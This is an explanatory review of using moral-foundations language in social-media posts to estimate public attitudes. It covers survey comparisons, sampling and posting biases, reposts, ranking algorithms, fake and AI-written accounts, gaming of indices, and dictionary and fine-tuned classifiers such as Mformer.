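# Using moral language in social-media posts to track public attitudes: validity, bias and the risk of manipulation

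## Moral language, attitudes and nowcasting

Moral language is wording that presents something as right or wrong, or that appeals to a moral value such as kindness, fair treatment or respect for the law. People use it when they argue about public policy, and much of this argument now happens on social media, where researchers can collect millions of posts. A classifier (a word list, a trained model or a prompted language model) gives each post a moral score, a number or label for its moral content. Researchers then add up the scores for each place and period to produce a moral index, which they follow over time.

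Some researchers and agencies hope to use such an index to measure public attitudes, because opinion surveys are slow and expensive. An attitude is a person's evaluation of an issue or policy, for or against, and people have attitudes whether or not they post about them. It is unclear whether a count of moral words can substitute for a survey.

### Moral foundations theory

Most classifiers use categories from moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph set out in 2004. They wanted to explain why moral judgments vary so much between cultures yet reflect similar concerns. They proposed that people everywhere share a small set of moral intuitions, called foundations, and that each culture builds its own morality on them. The original list had five foundations, each with a positive and a negative pole, which researchers often call its virtue and its vice.

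Suppose a town wants to turn a closed hotel into a shelter for homeless families. Any of the five could turn up in the argument, as in these invented posts:

| Foundation | Negative pole | Invented post | Position on the shelter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Harm | "Kids are sleeping in cars in January. Open the hotel." | For |
| Fairness | Cheating | "Our side of town has three shelters already. The hill has none. How is that fair?" | Against |
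| Loyalty | Betrayal | "These families are from here. We look after our own." | For |
| Authority | Subversion | "The council held its hearings and voted. Respect the decision." | For |
| Purity (or sanctity) | Degradation | "Right beside the old churchyard? That ground is sacred." | Against |

Supporters and opponents of a plan can appeal to the same moral foundation. Someone could oppose the shelter out of care, because the hotel stands on a fast road with no pavement. Whether a post uses the positive or negative pole of a foundation doesn't determine its stance either. The post about children in cars supports the plan by describing a harm, the negative pole of care.

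Psychologists call care and fairness the individualizing foundations, because they protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and purity the binding ones, because they hold groups together. In *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (2009), Jesse Graham, Haidt and Brian Nosek reported that American liberals endorsed care and fairness much more strongly than the other three, while conservatives endorsed all five more equally. This finding is a large part of the theory's appeal to political researchers, because if values line up with political camps, moral words might carry political information.

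Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) have since divided fairness into equality and proportionality. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic), they used data from 25 populations to show that these are distinct concerns. Equality means equal treatment and equal outcomes, and proportionality means that people get what their effort or merit deserves. A person can care about both or neither. An index with a single fairness label combines different complaints, since "unfair" in a tax debate may mean that the rich keep too much or that hard workers keep too little. For *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022) had annotators label 16,123 Reddit comments under the newer six-foundation scheme. They also needed a category for "thin" morality, which covers judgments that something is wrong without reference to a particular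 foundation.

The main dispute over moral foundations theory is whether the foundations are separate mechanisms in the mind. *Morality in Our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics* (Gray and Pratt, 2024) argues that moral judgments share one basis, perceived harm, and that cultures differ in what they perceive as harmful. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* (Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues, 2022) found about nine different meanings of purity in the research literature. It found no good evidence of a distinct purity mechanism, but strong evidence that purity matters in moral rhetoric. A purity label can therefore still describe how people talk, even if the mind has no separate mechanism for purity.

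### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

A council officer in the shelter town who wants to know "where people stand morally" could mean at least four things. The figures below are invented.

The officer could mean how much moral language residents post. Suppose they posted 1,000 messages about the shelter last week, and 600 contained moral language. Loyalty was the most common moral foundation because the slogan "look after our own" had become popular and both sides were using it against each other.

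Or the question could be about the moral values the posters hold. To find out, someone has to ask them, usually with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. In its original 30-item form, respondents rate how relevant various considerations are when they decide what is right or wrong, and how far they agree with a set of moral statements. Suppose the posters filled it in and came out highest on care, with loyalty near the bottom. They wrote about loyalty because that was the argument going on. (The questionnaire has troubles of its own. As Atari and colleagues acknowledge, a test of the short version in 27 countries found that scores may not be comparable between them, since patterns of response differ. Their revised questionnaire is an attempt to repair this.)

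The officer might instead want to know how strongly people see the shelter as a moral issue, which psychologists call moral conviction. Skitka, Hanson and colleagues (2021), in *The Psychology of Moral Conviction*, review about two decades of work that measures it by asking people directly, for example by having them rate on a five-point scale how much their feelings about an issue are "connected to your core moral beliefs or convictions". They object to researchers deciding in advance which issues are moral, because people can hold the same position for different reasons. Novak and Skitka (2025), in *Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction*, give the example of three people who support legal marijuana, one because they enjoy the drug, another because most states seem to be heading that way, and a third because they think prohibition is wrong. Suppose most people posting in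 the shelter town rate themselves near the bottom of the scale and are mainly bothered by traffic. They may be certain about the traffic and care a great deal about it, but certainty and importance are different from moral conviction, and Skitka and colleagues warn against substituting either for it.

Last, there is plain support for the policy. Suppose 70% of the posters favour the shelter.

The posts contain a lot of moral language, much of it about loyalty, while the values of the people posting centre on care, their conviction is weak and support is high. None of these findings could have been worked out from the others, and each can change without the others. If a quarrel breaks out next week, the volume of moral language may double without any resident changing their values, conviction or vote. These findings also describe only the people who post, while the officer presumably answers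 to the whole town.

An officer deciding whether to build needs to know how much public support there is. To judge whether a compromise is possible, the officer may have more use for a measure of moral conviction, because people with strong moral convictions are less willing to compromise and more likely to become politically active. A moral index directly measures only the language people use, so support and conviction have to be inferred from it, if they can be inferred at all.

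### Nowcasting and the gap that surveys leave

Researchers usually measure public attitudes by asking a sample of people the same questions. Surveys take time and money to design, conduct and process, and national samples often include few people from any one area. A simple random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way. If those people are spread evenly over 50 regions, each region has 20 respondents and a margin of about 22 points, which is too wide for most decisions. Amaya, Bach and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Strength of Attitudes in Social Media Data*, describe the hope that new data sources could produce statistics faster, more cheaply and for smaller areas.

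Economists have long faced a similar delay, and their remedy is nowcasting. *Now-casting and the real-time data flow* (Bańbura, Giannone and colleagues, 2013) defines it as predicting the present, the very near future and the very recent past. The standard case is gross domestic product (GDP). The first official estimate for the United States arrives about a month after the quarter ends, and at the time of the paper the euro area's took two or three weeks longer. A nowcasting model uses data from past quarters to relate GDP to figures that appear sooner, such as monthly industrial output and business surveys. It then uses those figures to estimate the current quarter's GDP before the official number comes out. The estimates improve as more data arrive during the quarter.

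Surveys are among the early data in economic nowcasting, valuable because they are prompt, but in nowcasting public attitudes the survey result is the slow figure that the moral index is meant to anticipate. More importantly, a moral index is harder to check. An economist who nowcasts GDP badly finds out within weeks, when the official estimate appears. Someone who nowcasts support for a shelter in one town may never find out, because nobody was going to survey that town, which is why the index was built. A moral index therefore needs good surveys in at least some places and periods, so that its makers can learn how the index relates to survey results and how far off their estimates are.

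There is a good case for trying. Posts are available within minutes of an event, including events nobody could have planned a survey around. They are also unprompted. As Sen, Flöck and colleagues (2019), in *TED-On*, point out, people who answer a survey know that they are taking part in a study and may shade their answers to look good, while people who post are usually unaware that a researcher will read them. (They do have an audience, of course, and may shade their words for that.)

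The most interesting argument for the method is that posts may contain people's reasons. Imagine two towns where 55% support a shelter. Opponents in the first complain that their district gets every shelter, while opponents in the second say the site is sacred. A yes-or-no poll would give the same result in both towns, but the moral language in posts would suggest spreading shelters across districts in the first and finding another building in the second. A pollster could learn the same reasons from an open-ended question, but someone would have to think of asking it, and pay for it, every time the argument changed.

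*Online and Social Media Data As an Imperfect Continuous Panel Survey* puts response rates for election surveys below 10%. The equivalent figure for social media is much lower, since on any given day only a small fraction of one percent of people online choose to discuss a given topic. The researcher also has no control over the question those few people are answering.

### From posts to an attitude

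Inferring public attitudes from posts takes several steps, and each relies on an assumption that can fail even if the others hold. Survey researchers distinguish measurement errors, where the number does not capture the concept, from representation errors, where the people counted do not match the population. Sen and colleagues apply this distinction to online data, and both kinds of error can affect an index of moral language in posts.

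Before scoring any posts, the analyst picks a platform and search terms, and assumes that the retrieved posts are about the issue and come from people in the place of interest.

Turning posts into moral scores then assumes that the classifier's labels match a careful reader's, and that its error rate is the same in every place and month compared. A tweet quoted in Kaur and Sasahara (2016), *Quantifying moral foundations from various topics on Twitter conversations*, shows how a score can mislead. Its writer called arming Al Qaeda treasonous and praised those who expose a government's illegal acts. Their method, which compares a tweet's words with lists of words for moral violations, scored it highest on authority. The tweet is about authority, but anyone who read the score as a sign of deference to government would conclude the opposite of what the writer meant.

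Turning scores into a moral index usually means taking an average. If *n* posts from one region in one week have scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the index is

*M* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*.

*M* is an average over posts, and reading it as an average over people assumes that nobody posts much more than anybody else. If nine of ten residents post once each without loyalty language, and the tenth posts eleven times, always with it, loyalty appears in 11 of 20 posts, or 55%, though only one resident in ten has used it. Comparing *M* from week to week also assumes that roughly the same sort of people keep posting. Otherwise the index can move when nobody has changed how they talk.

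The claim about attitudes comes last. In its simplest form the analyst supposes that

*A* = *a* + *bM*,

where *A* is the share of the public that supports the policy, and *a* and *b* are constants estimated from periods that have both a survey and an index. The assumption is that *b* differs from zero and stays put. It is the one that deserves most suspicion. In the shelter town, moral language might surge in March because opponents have organised and again in April because supporters have answered them. The index rises both times, and the sign of *b* has flipped in between.

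In *Measuring Public Opinion with Social Media Data*, Klašnja, Barberá and colleagues (2018) describe much the same difficulties for social-media opinion research in general: identifying opinions in posts, accounting for unrepresentative users, and generalising from individuals to the public. Collecting more posts does little to solve these problems, because a larger sample reduces random error but not the bias that arises when a classifier misreads sarcasm or one camp posts more than the other.

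### Moral language about the war in Ukraine

Researchers can move quickly from measuring moral language to giving advice about the public, as Amjadi and John (2025) did in *Count on Me*, a study of the Russia–Ukraine war. They collected over 1.1 million English-language tweets about the conflict from 36 weeks between February and September 2022. They sorted the tweets into five regions: the United States, European countries that joined NATO before the end of the Cold War, those that joined after it, Ukraine and Russia. They then used a commercial word-counting program to score every tweet against a dictionary of moral words, and compared weekly averages.

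Loyalty words were the most common, followed by care words, and fairness words hardly appeared. Positive words outnumbered negative ones overall, but within the care category people wrote more about harm than about compassion. The United States and the older NATO members used moral words at the highest rate and Russia at the lowest. The mix was fairly stable over the 36 weeks.

Amjadi and John describe these results as showing how the public conceptualizes the war, but of the four quantities in the shelter example, they measured only the amount of moral language. They partly acknowledge this limitation, writing that their analysis "does not attempt to characterize beliefs or attitudes expressed in Twitter content" and that English-language tweets cannot represent the population of any country. But they also advise policymakers to tailor messages to the moral language found in each region,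 and suggest that doing so can raise public support for war-related policies. They ran no experiment on messages, so this advice relies on other people's research and on the assumption that audiences are most persuaded by the words they use most.

Amjadi and John favour the explanation that loyalty is prominent because war strengthens attachment to one's own group. It may also be prominent because it is hard to write about a war between states without mentioning nations, allies and enemies. To the extent that a dictionary counts such words as loyalty, the loyalty score will be high whatever the writers value. Amjadi and John read 1,000 random tweets to check that their search had worked, and over 97% were about the war, but they report no similar check of the moral scores.

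The Russian figures are the least reliable. Weekly counts across the five regions ranged from about 100 tweets to about 100,000, and Russian activity had almost disappeared by the end of April. The two researchers note that this was probably because of government censorship and, in some cases, Twitter's action against accounts. For most of the period, the Russian results therefore reflect a small number of people who were still posting about the war on Twitter, in English, from a country that was punishing people for what they said about it.

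## Whose posts are counted and how the count can be distorted

Every moral index leaves out most of the public. One that relies on the few people who kept tweeting in English from wartime Russia is an extreme case. Whose posts are counted depends on which platform analysts choose, what they search for and how they count the results, all of which they decide before scoring any posts.

### The platform

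Pew Research Center asked 5,511 American adults between January and June 2026 which platforms they ever use. The table gives percentages, with people who lean towards a party counted as its members.

| Platform | All adults | Aged 18–29 | Aged 65+ | Men | Women | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 84 | 95 | 65 | 85 | 83 | 84 | 86 |
| Facebook | 70 | 69 | 59 | 63 | 77 | 74 | 68 |
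| Instagram | 51 | 79 | 21 | 45 | 56 | 47 | 56 |
| TikTok | 37 | 65 | 11 | 31 | 43 | 33 | 42 |
| Reddit | 25 | 40 | 6 | 27 | 23 | 20 | 32 |
| X (formerly Twitter) | 18 | 31 | 7 | 23 | 14 | 20 | 19 |

Much of the research on moral language uses tweets, but fewer than one in five American adults use X, and those who do are disproportionately young and male. Users appear balanced by party, but an index of posts leaves out those who only read, so the people it counts may not be.

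The people who post on a platform can differ greatly in their politics from those who use it. Törnberg (2025), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, used two national election surveys to weight X's users by how often they said they posted about politics. On this measure, Democrats led Republicans by about 45 points in 2020, but Republicans had a modest lead by 2024, even though the user base still leaned slightly Democratic. The exact size of this swing, roughly 50 points, depends on how Törnberg converted answers such as "multiple times per day" into numbers of posts. The national vote margin moved by about six points between those elections. An index built from posts on X would have shown a much larger political shift, largely because many Democrats kept reading but stopped posting.

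Posting also surges in response to different events on different platforms. Yuan and Chang (2025), in *Motivation, Attention, and Visual Platform Design*, collected about 2 million TikTok videos and 1.1 million Instagram posts from the 2024 presidential campaign. Around the time Kamala Harris entered the race, the number of TikTok posts about the economy, immigration and abortion more than tripled. Instagram had no similar increase then, but had a surge in late May, when Congress was voting on cryptocurrency rules.

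### What researchers can collect in 2026

Analysts often use whichever platform they can get data from, and the choice has narrowed. According to *Post-Post-API Age* (2025), Twitter announced in 2023 that it would end free access for academics, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, the main tool for studying public posts on Facebook and Instagram. X now charges by use. Czuryszkiewicz (2026) gives the price as half a cent per post read, so the 1.1 million tweets in Amjadi and John's Ukraine study would cost about $5,500. Bluesky, a smaller rival to X, is much easier to collect from, and *Politics and polarization on Bluesky* (2025) logged over a billion new posts. But according to Törnberg, Democrats have been retreating to Bluesky, among other places, so an analyst who chooses it for convenience also gets a politically skewed sample.

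In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to open their public data to researchers. Reddit joined the list of these platforms in August 2026 (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). X has been slower to comply. The European Commission fined it €120 million in December 2025, partly over researchers' access, and in July 2026 accepted its plan to fix the problems within six months. X promised free access for eligible researchers and agreed to drop contract terms that forbid them to copy public posts automatically (Bekavac and Palmieri, *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, 2026). Researchers can apply separately for platforms' internal data, but regulators had received only 49 applications by 19 May and were still assessing them (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). Guidance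 from the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, describes both routes as being for the study of systemic risk in the EU, so a council that only wants to know what residents think of a shelter would probably not qualify.

Researchers who do get access receive incomplete data. In *Auditing Meta and TikTok Research API Data Access under Article 40(12)*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) set up two accounts, recorded every post the platforms recommended to them during an election season, and then looked for the same posts through the platforms' research tools. They found about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts. Bekavac and Palmieri report that follower thresholds alone excluded 49% of the Instagram posts, so the tool favours large accounts over ordinary people. The audit covered only two accounts and some 4,000 posts, mostly political, and both companies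 have since changed their rules. Still, Yuan and Chang drew their data from the same two tools.

Between 18% and 23% of the TikTok posts became inaccessible within weeks, often because they had broken the platform's rules, and the rate for political posts was about double. These losses can distort trends. An analyst who collects this month's posts as they appear, but takes last year's from the archive, is comparing a full set with one from which moderators have already removed posts.

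### Keywords, place and language

Analysts usually find relevant posts by searching for words or by following a list of accounts. A list of political accounts misses most political talk. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) found that 70.5% of posts on political pages were political, but those pages supplied only 16.3% of all political posts. Pages with no political label supplied 30.8%, and news outlets 43.7%. People who argue about a shelter on a gardening page may differ from those who argue about it on a campaign page, and an index built from political accounts would include only the second group.

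Search words can distort the count more subtly, by selecting for the moral language the analyst wants to measure. Yuan and Chang identified posts on the anti-abortion side by hashtags that included #abortionismurder. Anyone who uses that tag has made a moral accusation, so posts found this way will contain more moral language than posts by people who express the same view mildly. The usual check is to vary the search list and see whether the index changes. If it changes a great deal when one slogan is dropped, the index was tracking use of that slogan.

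Location is harder to establish. Few people attach coordinates to their posts, so analysts rely on the location users write in their profiles, which may be out of date, a joke or blank. The errors may partly cancel out in a national index, but they can be serious for a single town, since a local dispute that attracts national attention will draw many posts from people who live elsewhere.

The choice of language also affects whose views are counted. In Catalonia, people whose first language is Catalan support independence more often than those whose first language is Spanish. An index of posts in Catalan would therefore overstate support, and an index of posts in Spanish would understate it. Combining the two solves the problem only if both groups post at the same rate.

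### Posts, reposts and people

A small minority of users writes most political posts. *National Politics on Twitter* (Pew Research Center, 2019) found that, among 2,427 American adults with public accounts followed for a year, 10% of users wrote 97% of the tweets mentioning national politics. A 2022 Pew analysis found that the typical user posted about politics three times a year. In a June 2025 Verasight poll, only 8% of adults said they often discuss politics on social media.

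Mixing platforms can make the imbalance worse. In the data for *Grievance Politics vs. Policy Debates* (2026), 2,695 users of Truth Social, the platform founded by Donald Trump, wrote about 476,000 posts, while 65,917 users of the Reddit forum r/Conservative wrote about 499,000. If an analyst pools these posts and counts them, one Truth Social user has, on average, as much weight as 23 Reddit users.

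The most active users are not a random sample of all users. *Relationship between ideology and language in the Catalan independence context* (2026) found that as its Twitter data was narrowed to more active users, the pro-independence share rose to 67% and opinions clustered more tightly around a few positions.

Reposts concentrate the count further. *The Structure of Participation and Attention in Arabic-Language Hezbollah Discourse on X* (2026) covers 8,148 users, of whom the top 1% (81 accounts) received 61.5% of all engagement. An index that counts every repost as a new post would mostly measure what those 81 accounts wrote. A repost is weak evidence of how the reposter would have put things, because it carries the original author's moral vocabulary. The case for including reposts is that people who pass on a message often agree with it, and many come no closer than this to posting their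 own views. In the same data, media accounts wrote a fifth of the posts, and an analyst interested in public attitudes would want to remove those as well.

### An even split that looks like six to one

Suppose 500 people support a policy and 500 oppose it, and opponents are three times as likely as supporters to post about it in moral terms. In an ordinary week, 50 supporters and 150 opponents write one moral post each, so opponents write 75% of the moral posts.

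Then an event angers the opponents and their posting doubles. They now write 300 moral posts and the supporters write 50, so the opponents' share rises to about 86% even though nobody has changed their mind.

In general, if a share *p* of the public is opposed and opponents produce *r* times as many moral posts per head as supporters, the opposed share of moral posts is

*q* = *rp* / (*rp* + 1 − *p*).

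With *p* at one half, *q* is 75% when *r* is 3 and about 86% when *r* is 6. An analyst can measure only *q* from the posts, which leaves *p* and *r* unknown. A survey run before the event would let the analyst work out that *r* was 3 and correct for it. But if *r* then rises to 6 and the analyst still assumes it is 3, the calibrated index will show opposition rising from 50% to 67% when it has not changed.

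In Pew's 2019 study of Twitter, people who strongly disapproved of President Trump made up 48% of the public and 55% of Twitter users, but wrote 72% of political tweets. Those who strongly approved made up 29% of the public and wrote 25% of political tweets. The remaining 23% of the public, who had milder views or none, wrote 3%. An index that compares only the two camps would not show that this group was almost absent.

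There is also some evidence that a heated argument changes who takes part. The Max Planck Society's *Online discussions* describes an experiment in which 520 Americans debated 20 political topics in private Reddit forums for four weeks. People who found the discussion toxic or polarized tended to stay silent, but those who were already active tended to comment more when they saw it that way. If this holds elsewhere, *r* is most likely to shift during the events people want an index to track.

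### What weighting and counting people can repair

Counting each person once is the simplest remedy. Whether it works depends on how the opponents' posting doubled.

| Period | Opposed share of moral posts | Opposed share of people posting | True opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the event | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| After, if the same 150 opponents post twice each | 86% | 75% | 50% |
| After, if 300 opponents post once each | 86% | 86% | 50% |

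Counting people instead of posts removes the false rise in opposition that appears when the same opponents post more often. It doesn't remove the false rise that appears when more opponents start posting, and it can't give the true level of opposition in either case because it misses people who said nothing. It is still worth doing because a small number of people write many of the posts.

Weighting is the standard remedy in surveys. Suppose older people make up half the public but write 90% of the posts, and 70% of older people and 30% of younger people oppose the policy. If supporters and opponents within each age group are equally likely to post, 66% of the posts will oppose the policy. Giving each older person's post less weight, so that each age group counts for half, lowers the figure to 50%, the true share among the public.

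Now suppose that both age groups are evenly split, and that in each, opponents are three times as likely to post as supporters. Posts from both groups are then 75% opposed, so any weighting of the two gives 75% instead of the true 50%. Weighting by age, sex or region corrects the bias only to the extent that those traits explain who posts, and it fails when people post because of their opinion. This is a particular concern with moral language, because people who think a policy is wrong have a reason to speak that people who think it merely sensible do not.

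Even where weighting could help, analysts can easily get the weights wrong. In Pew's 2019 data, people aged 18 to 29 wrote 20% of all tweets but only 4% of the political ones, while those aged 50 and over wrote 73% of the political ones. An analyst who gave younger people's posts less weight because X has young users would have made the bias worse. The weights have to match the people posting on the topic, and their traits are often unknown. Weighting by political leaning might do more good, but a study of over a million French posts about migration, described in The Loop's *Who reposts which media sources?*, could reliably estimate the leanings of only about 18% of users. The estimate required users to follow at least three members of parliament, and most people who are uninterested in politics don't.

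### Do moral words spread further?

Platforms may also distort the count by favouring moral language, whoever writes it. In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) analysed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted "moral-emotional" words, such as "hate", which appear in both a dictionary of moral words and a dictionary of emotional ones. Each additional moral-emotional word went with about 20% more retweets (19% for gun control, 17% for same-sex marriage and 24% for climate change), a pattern they called moral contagion. Words that were moral but not emotional made no clear difference for gun control or same-sex marriage, and each went with about 4% more retweets for climate change.

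In *Reconsidering evidence of moral contagion in online social networks*, Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) disputed the finding. They tested how well the moral contagion model predicted retweets in fresh data and compared it with a deliberately absurd model, in which a tweet's spread depends on how many times the letters X, Y and Z appear in it. The moral contagion model did no better. They also argued more broadly that correlations in very large, noisy datasets are easy to find but hard to interpret.

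Brady and Jay Van Bavel, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, then pooled 27 studies from five laboratories. Hendrix (2021), in *Psychologists observe moral contagion on Facebook & Twitter*, reports their estimate as 12% more sharing per word and says the pattern reappeared in five newer controversies, including mask-wearing and the death of George Floyd. The original result is therefore unlikely to have been a fluke of the three topics studied. But the pooled studies used the same methods, so their agreement can't show that the words cause the sharing. Angry users with large followings might use more of these words.

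A correlation between moral-emotional words and reposts is enough to bias a count that includes reposts, so someone building an index can leave that argument unresolved. The bias is probably modest. Suppose half of 100 original posts contain two moral-emotional words each, the other half contain none, and the plain posts average one repost each. If reposts are 20% higher for each moral-emotional word, the moral posts average 1.44 reposts, and the moral share of all posts, including reposts, rises from 50% to 55%. At 12% per word, it rises to 53%. Differences in who posts can bias the count far more, as in the earlier example of an even split.

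The size of the bias is easier to predict than its direction, which varies by topic. In the marriage debate, tweets with positive moral-emotional words got many more retweets, and tweets with negative ones got fewer. In the climate change debate, tweets with negative words got more retweets, and positive words had no clear effect. An index that includes reposts would exaggerate approval in the marriage debate and condemnation in the climate debate, so reposts should be counted separately.

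### Ranking algorithms

Most platforms choose which posts to show each user, and posts that more people see attract more replies and reposts. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) examined how often X's "For You" feed showed tweets linked to each party. After allowing for differences in engagement, tweets linked to several parties appeared more often than expected, but those linked to the Social Democrats and the Greens did not.

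An experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2026 and summarized by Nature Asia, compared X's algorithmic feed with a chronological one. The algorithm showed users more conservative and activist posts and fewer posts from traditional news outlets. People assigned to the algorithmic feed became more conservative in their policy priorities and more likely to follow conservative activists. Switching people back to the chronological feed had little effect.

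A social-media company can change its algorithm overnight, and the posts that people see, answer and repost will change with it, even if no one's views do. Over a longer period the algorithm may change people's views as well, and an index of public attitudes should then move. An analyst can't tell from the posts alone which has happened, but can at least record the dates of known algorithm changes and treat a jump in the index on one of those dates with suspicion, although companies don't announce every change.

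### Fake accounts and AI-written posts

A coordinated campaign uses many accounts, run by programs or by people, to make a view look more common than it is. Because so few people post about most topics, even a small campaign can distort the count. In the ordinary week of the earlier example, ten accounts posting ten supportive moral messages each would lower the opposed share from 75% to 50%. If the analyst counted each account once, the share would fall only to 71%. This method protects against a few accounts that post heavily, but not against a campaign with hundreds of accounts.

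Estimates of how common inauthentic accounts are vary with the method of detection, and analysts can rarely check an estimate because they know the true status of too few accounts. Detection usually looks for accounts that behave alike, such as by posting the same text within minutes of each other. Genuine campaigners also do this when a charity or a union gives its members a message to copy. Language models have made inauthentic accounts easier to miss, because they can produce endless different versions of one message.

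Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, ran an AI-text detector over posts from January 2022 to October 2024. The share it labelled as AI-written rose from about 2% to more than 37% on the publishing site Medium and the question site Quora, but only to about 2.5% on Reddit. These figures are two years old and include the detector's mistakes. They also don't measure deception. A resident who asks a chatbot to tidy up a complaint about the shelter is a real person with a real complaint, although some of the moral vocabulary may be the chatbot's.

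People are poor at spotting AI-written posts. In late 2024 and early 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted more than a thousand AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit debate forum, without telling its members. They reported that no member had voiced a suspicion that the comments were AI-written. The forum's moderators disclosed the experiment in April 2025, after the researchers had told them about it, and it was widely condemned. An analyst who checks an index by reading a random sample of posts should not expect to do better than the members did.

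### Why an influential index attracts gaming

Few people have much reason to manipulate an index that only academics read. Once people know that the index guides policy, anyone with a stake in that policy has a reason to distort it, and posting is easier than persuading the public. The social scientist Donald Campbell observed in the 1970s that the more a statistic is used to make decisions, the more pressure people will put on it.

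Much of this gaming would be legal and even sincere. If a residents' group learned that the council tracked fairness language, it could ask its members to complain about unfairness, and they might well believe what they wrote. Groups have always organized letters and petitions, but an official who receives 400 identical letters can see that someone organized them, which an official can't see from an average of moral scores.

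Gaming the index also undermines its calibration. Analysts estimate how the index relates to survey results from past periods, when nobody was trying to influence it, and then apply that estimate to a period when somebody is. *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media* (Iyer, 2025) reports a warning from Lisa Oswald and colleagues that the outspoken few can already distort legislators' positions. An official index would give those few a more direct way to influence legislators.

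Publishing the index's search words and scoring method, and limiting what the index can decide, is safer than keeping the method secret. Secrecy would make the index harder to game, but it would also prevent outsiders from finding honest mistakes in it and residents from contesting decisions based on it. If a surge in moral posts can only prompt the council to commission a survey, a campaign that floods the index could trigger a survey, but its extra posts would not count towards the results.

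## Scoring posts for moral content

Researchers first scored posts for moral content with word lists, then with models trained on posts that people had labelled, and most recently with prompted language models. They judge all three methods against human labels, which are an imperfect standard because people often disagree about what counts as moral language.

*Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a tweet that shows how hard it can be to label moral content. It begins "There is race war being engineered and financed right in front your eyes". The writer places the war in America, tells readers to wake up and ends with #alllivesmatter. Two of the three trained annotators who labelled the tweet chose harm, and the third chose care and fairness. None of them is clearly wrong, because the writer never mentions who is behind the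 war or who will suffer from it.

### Word lists

The original Moral Foundations Dictionary, by Jesse Graham and Jonathan Haidt, has 325 entries. Many are stems, such as "venerat", which covers "venerated" and "veneration". Expanding the stems brings the total to 591 words. A program looks up each word of a post in the dictionary and, if it finds a match, adds one to the count for that word's moral foundation. It then divides each count by the length of the post. Some words count toward two foundations. For example, "exploit" adds to both care and purity.

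The tweet has 18 words, including the hashtag. "War" is on the care list, so if nothing else matches, the tweet scores 1/18, or about 0.06, for care and zero for everything else. That fits the annotators' labels, but an 18-word review of a war film could get the same score.

A second version, MFD 2.0, has about 2,100 words. The extended dictionary (eMFD), from 2021, replaced experts' choices with probabilities. More than 850 people were each assigned news articles, with one foundation per article, and highlighted the passages that expressed that foundation. Each of the dictionary's 3,270 words has five scores, one per foundation, based on how often people looking for that foundation highlighted the word. "Suffer" scores 0.32 for care because people looking for care highlighted it 32% of the time.

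If *m* words in a post are in the dictionary, with care probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₘ, the post's care score is

(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₘ) / *m*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that only two words in the tweet match: "war", with 0.30 for care and 0.10 for fairness, and "race", with 0.10 for care and 0.20 for fairness. Averaging the two words' scores gives the tweet 0.20 for care and 0.15 for fairness. This is closer to the annotators' split, but nearly every post gets some score on nearly every foundation, so the analyst has to decide how high a score must be to count.

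Nguyen and colleagues found that the dictionaries have little in common. Almost 90% of the words in the extended dictionary appear in neither of the others. MFD 2.0 lists "father" under authority and "mother" under care, so posts that mention a mother score higher on care, whatever they are about. One 140-word post about a sister's drug addiction scored for authority because of the word "refuses" alone.

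Nguyen and colleagues compared classifiers by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random post that expresses a given moral foundation above a random post that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The three dictionaries scored between 0.54 and 0.69, while their trained model, Mformer, scored between 0.83 and 0.85.

The difference can change a study's findings. An earlier study used MFD 2.0 to score posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a personal conflict. In posts about family and marriage, every foundation except fairness looked prominent. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated the analysis with Mformer, only loyalty looked prominent in those posts.

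Word lists are therefore mainly of historical interest as measuring tools, although Amjadi and John still used one in their 2025 study of tweets about Ukraine. The advantage of word lists is that anyone can see exactly which words produced a score. An analyst with a better classifier can still use a word list to check whether a jump in the index came from a single slogan.

### Fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning starts with a language model that has learned general patterns from a large body of text. Researchers show it labelled posts, compare its output with the labels and adjust its weights to reduce the difference. The model processes the whole post at once, so "war" can count for more in a warning than in a film review.

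Mformer consists of five copies of the RoBERTa model, one for each foundation. Nguyen and colleagues trained them on nine-tenths of a collection of 87,135 tweets, Reddit comments and sentences from news articles, and tested them on the rest. Each copy scores a post between 0 and 1. They did best on tweets, with an AUC of up to 0.91, and worst on news sentences, at 0.71 to 0.75.

To turn these numbers into labels, someone has to choose a cut-off. In one analysis, Nguyen and colleagues counted the highest-scoring 20% of posts as containing a foundation. That is reasonable for comparing posts with one another, but an index that tracks attitudes over time needs a fixed cut-off. If an analyst reapplied the 20% rule each week, every foundation would appear in 20% of posts, whatever people wrote.

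MoralBERT, also from 2024, labels the two poles of each foundation separately, making ten labels in all. Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues point out in *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* that a post condemning harm need not express compassion, so merging the poles discards information. Nguyen and colleagues merged them because cultures differ over what counts as a virtue, and because having to choose between poles adds noise to the labels. An analyst who wants to know whether people are praising or condemning needs separate labels, but should expect more errors.

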